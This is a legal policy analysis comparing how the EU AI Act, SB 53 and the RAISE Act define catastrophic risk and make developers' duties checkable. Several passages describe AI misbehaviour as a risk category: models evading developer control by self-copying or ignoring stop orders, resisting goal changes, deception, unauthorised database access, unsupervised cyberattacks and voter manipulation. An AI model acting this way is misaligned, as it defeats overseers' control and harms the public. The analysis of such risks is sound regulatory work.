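# How the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make catastrophic risk duties checkable

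## The three laws, whom they cover and what it means to check a duty

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige the developers of the most advanced AI models to manage the risk of very large harm: a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, say, or one that slips out of its developer's control. The developer is the company that trains the model. (The EU text has "provider" for roughly the same role.)

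The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is by far the broadest of the three laws and covers subjects ranging from social scoring to the labelling of deepfakes. Its rules on large-scale risk take up a few articles in a chapter on general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mostly about large-scale risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and rewrote it in early 2026 after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Long stretches of it now match SB 53 almost word for word.

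Nobody knows how to measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so a law ordering developers to keep it below some figure would be unenforceable. The three laws instead require things that officials, and sometimes the public, can inspect: a written procedure, a report on each new model, test results and notice of an incident. These may not reveal much about the danger itself.

### Training compute and the thresholds

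All three laws identify advanced models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Computers use these operations to run text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

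That model would fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 threshold used by California and New York. To cross the higher threshold with the same data, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion weights. Both thresholds count total operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second.

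Compute is an imperfect test of danger because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The EU's drafters knew this, and the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble, treats the compute figure as an initial threshold to be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk too.

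An advantage of using compute is that a developer can tell well in advance that a model will cross the threshold, because training on this scale takes a lot of planning and a reserved supply of chips. For that reason, the next recital (in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*) gives the developer two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when the developer learns that it will.

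The EU and the states also give their compute thresholds different legal force. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 operations only creates a presumption. The actual test in Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, is whether the model has "high impact capabilities". A model that does is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its developer has heavier duties. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. Neither state law has an equivalent to these procedures, so a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if, and only if, it exceeds 10^26 operations.

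The state definition closes one loophole by counting compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. Without that rule, a developer could stop the first run just below the threshold and do the rest of the training under another name. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the thresholds. Among other factors, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who exceeds them. Outsiders mostly have to estimate this because large developers rarely publish their compute.

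### Who is covered

In California and New York, a second threshold, based on revenue, determines which duties a frontier developer has. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer must also write and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. "Large" means that the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a high-revenue group therefore qualifies, while a well-funded start-up with no product to sell does not qualify even if its model is powerful. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue threshold.

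| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations (a presumption) | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the reports | AI Office | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) |

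The laws start to apply at different stages. A company becomes a frontier developer under the state laws as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough compute. The AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point (current wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The state definitions therefore cover a model that its developer uses only in-house. It is less clear whether the EU duties cover such a model, because Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional EU obligations for models with systemic risk apply even if the model is open-source.

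The rewritten text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds the condition that a model must be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A chatbot open to New Yorkers presumably meets this condition. The act exempts accredited universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies preparing for EU enforcement. Judging by their size and models, the same three are almost certainly large frontier developers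 under California's SB 53, and Meta and xAI very probably are too, but SB 53 creates no public register to confirm this. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes. Under the RAISE Act, the DFS office must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with it.

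### The AI Act's four duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1) of the AI Act puts four duties on every developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft. The Act describes each duty in only a few lines, so a developer could read "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" as requiring a few hours of work or a permanent staff of two hundred.

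The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to narrow that range. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern general-purpose models in general. Its third chapter, Safety and Security ("the Code" below), sets out practices for managing systemic risk and is relevant only to the few developers covered by Article 55.

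The four duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than it would otherwise have. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

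The Commission and the AI Board have found that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, but signatories must still show that they comply. CSET wrote that the Code gives them a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. That seems too strong, because Article 55 attaches that phrase to harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write.

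In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM are on it, as are Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other twelve are mostly smaller or more specialised companies, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Elon Musk's xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, and must find another way to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The list used to be longer, since Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, reported 26 first signatories in August 2025, and the Commission's page offers no explanation for the difference. The total says little about catastrophic risk in any case, because many of these companies have no model anywhere near the frontier. (A figure of more than 180 signatories, which appears in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), belongs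 to a different code, on the EU's transparency requirements.)

Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and set stricter requirements than the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta still had not signed a year later. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either.

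Article 55 still applies to companies that do not sign the Code if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they lose an agreed way of proving compliance. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply to Meta that companies using alternative means "risk facing increased regulatory scrutiny". The spokesperson also called the Code a solid benchmark. CSET similarly expected the Code to signal how much depth and rigour the Commission will look for in any substitute. The AI Office will therefore probably compare a non-signatory's work with the Code.

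### When the duties apply

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). During the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties against developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office instead held technical compliance dialogues, which it still turns to first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office can also demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market.

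The EU amended the Act shortly before that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category defined by use, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It did not delay the systemic-risk duties, which had already applied for a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent information site, found that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The enforcement powers also took effect on schedule, as WSGR's law firm alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirmed the next day. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office used the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose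 models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Until then, there is no record of compliance with the New York law to examine. Both state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House wants Congress to override them.

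### "Trust but verify"

The thinking behind SB 53 comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed principles in the spirit of "trust but verify" and took no side on any particular legislation.

The state should trust developers with a good deal, because they know their models best. It should build on their expertise and require them to publish information about what they do, but other people need to verify their claims. Bommasani and colleagues looked at consumer products and energy, and concluded that relying on industry expertise works well when there are also robust ways to check safety claims independently. For AI, they recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

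SB 53 adopted the measures on publishing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Its requirements for outside evaluation are weaker. A large frontier developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved with each model, but a developer that used none could meet the disclosure duty by saying so.

### Three questions to ask of a duty

"Verify" can mean several things, some far harder than others. Suppose a developer's safety framework contains a single promise. Before the company releases a model, three outside biologists will spend two weeks trying to get the model to help them make a dangerous pathogen, and the company will hold the model back if they succeed.

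Anyone can find out in a minute whether a required document exists. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework on its website, so any two people who look will agree on whether it is there. Checking that the framework covers the ten topics the statute lists takes longer, but it is the same kind of work.

Whether the developer did what the document says also has a definite answer. For example, it is a matter of fact whether the biologists came and whether they had two weeks or four days. But the evidence is in contracts, test logs and emails inside the company, and an outsider will not see it unless the developer shares it, an employee speaks up, or a regulator has the power to demand it. People can still disagree about borderline cases, such as how much help counts as help, though a carefully drafted promise leaves less room for disagreement.

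If the three biologists did everything the framework promised and made no progress, that would be real evidence that the risk is low, but it wouldn't settle whether the risk is low enough. A better team might have succeeded in week three, and somebody may find a way around the model's safeguards a month after release. Estimating the chance that some user kills more than 50 people would also require estimating how many people want to do such a thing, how many of them lack only the knowledge, and what else would stop them.

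The track record of frontier models is too short to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can rule out only rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Fifty model-years (the total number of years that all models have been in use) without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only rates above about 6% per model per year. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, even assuming that next year's models are no more dangerous than last year's.

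Even if everyone agreed that the risk was one in 10,000, they could still disagree about whether that is low enough, and more testing would not settle the disagreement. One person might weigh the risk against the medicines the model may help discover, while another might think no company has the right to impose it on people who never agreed to it.

SB 53's wording follows the same divisions. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Writing and publishing fall under the first question and implementing and complying under the second, but no verb covers the third. The RAISE Act uses the same four verbs. The AI Act does address the third question, because it defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity and requires developers to mitigate it. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if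 it finds the systemic risk acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The risk estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a developer can give the probability in words.

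## What counts as a catastrophic or systemic risk

The duties in each law depend on how it defines "catastrophic risk" (in California and New York) or "systemic risk" (in the EU). If a danger falls outside the definition, a developer can leave it out of its risk documents, however serious it is.

### The definition shared by California and New York

Section 22757.11 of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and section 1420 of the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of three listed things.

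The developer's work includes storing a model as well as developing, using or deploying it. A model that nobody outside the company has used can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, for example because someone might steal it.

Neither statute defines "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence law, a foreseeable harm is roughly one that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. This gets easier to show as evidence builds up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so a developer could hardly call another such break-in unforeseeable. "Material" is harder to interpret. Since the harm must already be enormous, the word probably refers to likelihood and excludes very remote possibilities,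 but neither statute specifies how remote.

A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. This matters because a weapons attack also requires a willing attacker, materials and equipment. The New York State Senate's text also lets a large frontier developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. SB 53 has no such provision, though a developer could presumably make the same argument in a California court.

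The incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or loss of over $1 billion. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. "Serious injury" is not defined. Months in intensive care would surely count, but lasting psychological harm might not.

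Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it includes data and trade secrets as well as buildings. It is less clear whether to count costs that are not damage to something a person owns, such as a factory's lost sales while its computers are down, or the wages of the people who repair them. These can make up much of the total cost of a cyberattack.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude a fall in the value of equity from the damage they count. If an attack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts toward the threshold. Without this rule, a fall in share prices could make a minor incident legally catastrophic.

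### The three kinds of conduct

Even a very large harm counts only if the model does something on the statutory list. One entry is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help, not the person receiving it, so the definition covers a model that gives a novice advice as good as a virologist's. If a legitimate laboratory has an accident after following a model's bad advice, the definition probably doesn't cover it, because nobody was making or releasing a weapon.

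Another entry covers a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. These crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which a court might not accept that a model has, and the comparison with a human avoids that question.

The requirement that no human is supervising the model excludes many cases. Suppose a criminal gang has a model write its attack software, checks every step, and shuts down a power grid, killing 200 people. The attack doesn't fit this entry because the gang was supervising the model. This is odd because the legislators' findings at the start of SB 53 name AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers that led them to act.

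The remaining entry is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that copies itself to an outside server, or keeps running after an order to stop, would be a clear example. A jailbreak, where a user gets around a model's safety training, is less clear because the user is in control but the developer has arguably lost some control. If jailbreaks count, the attack on the power grid may be covered. But "evading" suggests that the model itself is escaping control, so the narrower reading, which excludes jailbreaks, seems better.

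SB 53's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". The law can therefore protect a frontier developer's employee who warns about one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's safety framework doesn't have to cover that model.

### The three exclusions

The exclusion most likely to matter in practice covers risks from information that a model outputs but that is also publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form." A model that recites a page of a standard chemistry textbook adds little to the danger. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model turns facts scattered across forty papers into step-by-step instructions, or helps someone work out why an experiment failed, which a textbook can't do.

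The public source must also be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its own model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. If somebody has posted the chatbot's answer on a public website, the statutes don't make clear whether the source is the website or the chatbot.

Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a frontier model. They do not exclude lawful activity by state, local or foreign governments.

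Finally, the laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion seems to add almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are a small part of someone else's product.

### The EU definition

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk by several broad conditions. It doesn't specify a number of victims, a sum of money or a list of things the model must do.

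Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products. For instance, a flaw in one widely used model could show up in thousands of applications.

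"Significant impact on the Union market" is an odd phrase for an epidemic or a rigged election, though it makes more sense given that the EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market. It still leaves unclear how large a harm must be to count, because an attack that injures 60 people in one town might have no noticeable effect on a market of some 450 million people.

*Recital 110*, in the EU AI Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is the nearest thing to a measure of size. However, a recital only guides interpretation, and the list of examples is expressly incomplete.

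Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. But an ability that only the best models had last year may be ordinary next year. Read literally, the definition would then no longer cover a risk that comes from this ability, even though the risk is no smaller and more models pose it. Under the state laws, by contrast, a dangerous answer remains unacceptable even if other models give it too.

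Experts disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code support a narrow reading. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

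In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren worries more about the models this would leave out. A model can lag behind the frontier in general ability and still help someone carry out a cyberattack, so Vanschoren suggests that safety tests, which look directly for harmful behaviour, should help decide which models carry systemic risk.

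### How the Code makes the definition workable

A developer can't do much with the phrase "society as a whole", so the Code provides a list and a procedure. The list contains four "specified" systemic risks, which every signatory must assess for its model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers both attacks and accidents. The Code mentions models that make it much easier for malicious people to get started, and models that greatly increase the damage they can do.
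- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model that creates or improves other AI systems on its own.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

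The first three EU categories overlap with the state list but are broader. Cyber offence includes attacks by a criminal gang that supervises its model at every step, and the weapons category includes laboratory accidents. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start by listing candidates under the five areas named in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which range from privacy and public mental health to concentration of power and animal welfare. They must also consider research and forecasts, past incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

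Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each candidate risk. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, all taken from the Act: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale. Six other characteristics count in favour of calling a risk systemic, including speed, irreversibility and the chance of setting off further harm. The possible sources listed in the Code include 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning; 10 tendencies, such as resisting changes to a model's goals; and 13 features of a model's set-up and surroundings, such as its access to tools and its number of users. Signatories must write scenarios of how the harm could come about for each risk they identify as systemic.

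Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, so a signatory has to consider the risk that millions of people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. One developer might drop this risk, reasoning that much weaker chatbots also attracted dependent users and that the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities. Another might keep it, reasoning that better memory and greater persuasive skill make it a frontier risk. Both would have followed the procedure. In cases of doubt, the Code calls for a good-faith interpretation in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, but both developers were already working from those definitions.

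The four specified risks avoid this problem because signatories must assess them. Some are easier to test than others. Vanschoren, who worked from a late draft of the Code, found in 2025 that tests for cyber offence were fairly mature, that several groups were developing tests for biological and chemical weapons, and that testing for harmful manipulation was at an early stage. An assessment of manipulation could therefore be long but contain little measurement.

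### Four cases

Because the definitions classify risks rather than events, we ask for each event below whether a foreseeable and material risk of exactly that event would count. We assume that all three laws cover the model and that its developer has signed the Code.

| Case | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI Act and the Code | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen that seriously injures 60 people | Yes, if the help is expert-level and not public in a similar form | Yes, as a biological risk | Whether every harmful germ is a "weapon"; whether 60 injuries have a significant impact on the Union market |
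| A model carries out an unattended cyberattack that costs $900 million | No | Yes, as cyber offence | Which costs count as damage to or loss of property |
| A model carries out forty linked, unattended attacks that cost $50 million each | Yes if they are one incident, no if they are forty | Yes, as cyber offence | What makes several attacks a "single incident" |
| A model manipulates voters on a large scale, with no physical harm | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Whether manipulation of voters outside the EU counts |

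Under the state laws, the pathogen case can qualify without any deaths, because serious injuries count equally. The outbreak might spread from person to person for months, but all the injuries would still arise from a single release. The outbreak might be too small to meet the EU's definition alone. A signatory of the Code can't skip the assessment for that reason, since the Code lists biological risk regardless of the expected number of victims.

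The $900 million attack is just below the state threshold, so whether it qualifies as catastrophic can depend on which losses count. Suppose the $900 million is all damage to property, and the victims also lose $200 million in sales. If lost sales count as lost property, the total is $1.1 billion, which is above the threshold. The attack would also qualify if it shut down hospitals and more than 50 patients died.

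The forty attacks cost $2 billion in total, twice the threshold, but each one reaches only 5% of it. They could count as one incident, because the same model exploited the same flaw in the same week, or as forty, because there were forty victims and forty break-ins. Insurers faced a similar question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they spent years in court with the World Trade Center's leaseholder over whether two planes had caused one "occurrence" or two.

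SB 53 includes an instruction for courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours treating a coordinated campaign as one incident. The RAISE Act has no such instruction, so the same words could in principle lead to different results in the two states. The issue does not arise under the Code, which names "attack scaling" as part of cyber offence.

Manipulating voters is the easiest case to classify under state law. It involves no deaths, injuries or lost property, so it can't be a catastrophic risk, even if the model acted entirely on its own and escaped its developer's control. The Code covers it explicitly. Article 55 concerns systemic risks at Union level, so a developer might argue that it doesn't apply to manipulating voters in Ohio, but a model that can do that can probably manipulate voters in Austria too.

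### What a developer can know before the harm

Several elements of the state definition can be observed only after a disaster. These include the number of people injured, the amount of damage and whether there was one incident or many. Even then, applying "materially contribute" requires judging what the attacker would have managed without the model.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are good for classifying events that have already occurred, but they do little to help a developer decide which scenarios to study. Almost any realistic weapons scenario includes some chance of more than 50 victims. For example, a developer that thinks an engineered pathogen could injure 40 people can hardly rule out that it would injure 60, or 6,000.

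The listed conduct is easier to examine beforehand. A developer can test whether novices with access to a model get further towards a dangerous experiment than novices without it, whether the model can break into a practice network unaided, and whether it shuts down when ordered to. A librarian could check whether the instructions a model gives are already public. These tests don't measure how many people would be hurt, but other people can repeat them and compare the results.

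The EU definition also combines things a developer can check with things it must predict. A developer can compare a model's abilities with those of rival models and count the model's users. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, notes that an annex to the Act uses 10,000 registered business users as one indicator of reach. But the legislators accepted in Recital 111 that a model's full capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market, so some evidence of a risk may arrive after the developer has decided to release the model.

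None of the definitions gives a probability threshold. Even the EU's definition of risk, which mentions both probability and severity, has no figure for either and no rule for combining them. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 51. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 5 expected deaths for the first and 5.1 for the second. A developer in California that treats any probability below 1 in 1,000 as immaterial would ignore the first scenario and plan for the second, and the statute provides no way to tell whether that cut-off is right.

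The definitions don't set a time period either. A constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe per month comes to about 1.2% over a year and 5.8% over five years. Whether the risk looks material may depend on which figure the developer reports. Developers make similar choices when they set acceptance criteria under the Code.

### Fixed thresholds or an open definition

The best argument for the states' approach is that a developer, a regulator and an employee considering whistleblowing can all apply the same numbers. Each knows that 10 injuries fall below the threshold and 500 exceed it. The narrow scope also keeps attention on extreme events. A safety team that has to cover bias, privacy, misinformation and engineered pandemics in the same report may spend too little time on the pandemics.

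The objection is that this clarity comes mostly after the event, as the pathogen example shows, and that the definition excludes some very large harms. The $900 million attack is a borderline case of the kind any numerical threshold produces. The power grid example is more troubling because 200 people die, yet the risk may not count as catastrophic because a human was supervising the model. The list of conduct narrows the state definition much more than the numerical thresholds do.

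A fixed list of dangers can also go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the laws of California, New York and now Illinois, defends transparency duties partly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same concern applies to a closed list. Ziosi expects California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own progress. The Code already names AI research as a capability to consider, while the state definition covers self-improvement only if it leads to one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

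The main advantage of the EU's definition is its breadth. It can cover hacking supervised by a person, a campaign of many small attacks, election manipulation, and dangers that nobody has thought of yet, without a legislature having to add each one.

Carey argues that this openness has serious drawbacks. The definition of high-impact capabilities is recursive, because it measures the most advanced models against the most advanced models. The Act also gives developers little guidance on which harms to prevent, so in practice the companies that create the risk help define it. Carey expects them to favour risks they can quantify with technical tests, and notes that a draft of the Code had moved fundamental-rights risks to a secondary list.

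The final Code partly answers this objection. A signatory can't decide that the four specified risks don't count, and they include harmful manipulation even though it is hard to test. Carey's criticism still applies to all other risks. Fundamental rights are one of the five headings, but no specified risk is mainly about them, and the chatbot example shows how easily a developer can justify excluding a risk on the longer list.

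For the most extreme dangers, the EU and California approaches are closer than their wording suggests. A developer that studies weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control for California will already have much of the material it needs for the EU. The main differences are in how the two treat manipulation, attacks under human supervision, and harms that build up through many smaller events.

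The EU can also bring new dangers into consideration more easily than either state, without changing the Act. When the AI Office communicates relevant information about one, signatories must take it into account when they next look for systemic risks. In New York, the DFS office can recommend updates to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which start in 2028. California's yearly review of its thresholds doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

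## The duty to write a safety framework and follow it

Developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean internet company Naver. The frameworks mostly use if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, its developer will put certain safeguards in place before going further. A developer that broke such a promise could expect bad press but would seldom be sued.

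The California legislature found that the major developers already had frameworks but that not all of them gave the public enough information, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. In California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it made each developer's framework binding on that developer, rather than replacing the frameworks with its own safety rules. For example, a company that promises in its framework to bring in three outside biologists breaks the law if it doesn't, but a competitor that never made that promise can lawfully do without them.

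California has regulated privacy policies in a similar way for about twenty years. A commercial website that collects personal information from Californians must post a privacy policy, and it can break the law by not following it. Many of these policies are long and permissive, so it is worth looking closely at how developers word their safety frameworks.

### Which document is binding

A developer can have more than one safety policy. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would be its SB 53 document, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would stay voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its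 approach to the most serious risks.

The split matters where the two documents differ, as they do on cyber risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber ability, until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework covers nearly the same abilities in nearly the same words, but reaching it triggers no automatic halt. OpenAI instead decides how to proceed based on whether it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

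Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law does this only for commitments in the compliance framework. A developer can drop a commitment that appears only in its voluntary policy about as easily as before, although the law still bans it from making misleading public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 refers to one framework covering ten matters, so a court would probably start with the document that the developer put forward for that purpose. One could argue that OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is binding too. It fits fairly well the statute's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

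### The ten matters

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten matters. The table lists each matter with OpenAI's answer from its Frontier Governance Framework. The last column assumes that an investigator has full access to the company's records.

| Matter | OpenAI's answer | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Its approach is "informed by" several standards, including one from the US standards institute NIST | Very little |
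| 2. Thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control; none yet for harmful manipulation | Whether OpenAI compared a model with the tiers |
| 3. Mitigations based on those assessments | "Appropriate" measures, tailored to the model and its release | Whether there were any, but hardly whether they were the right ones |
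| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Whether a review took place and what it concluded |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing |
| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report | An assessment at least every 12 months; material changes published within 30 days | The dates |
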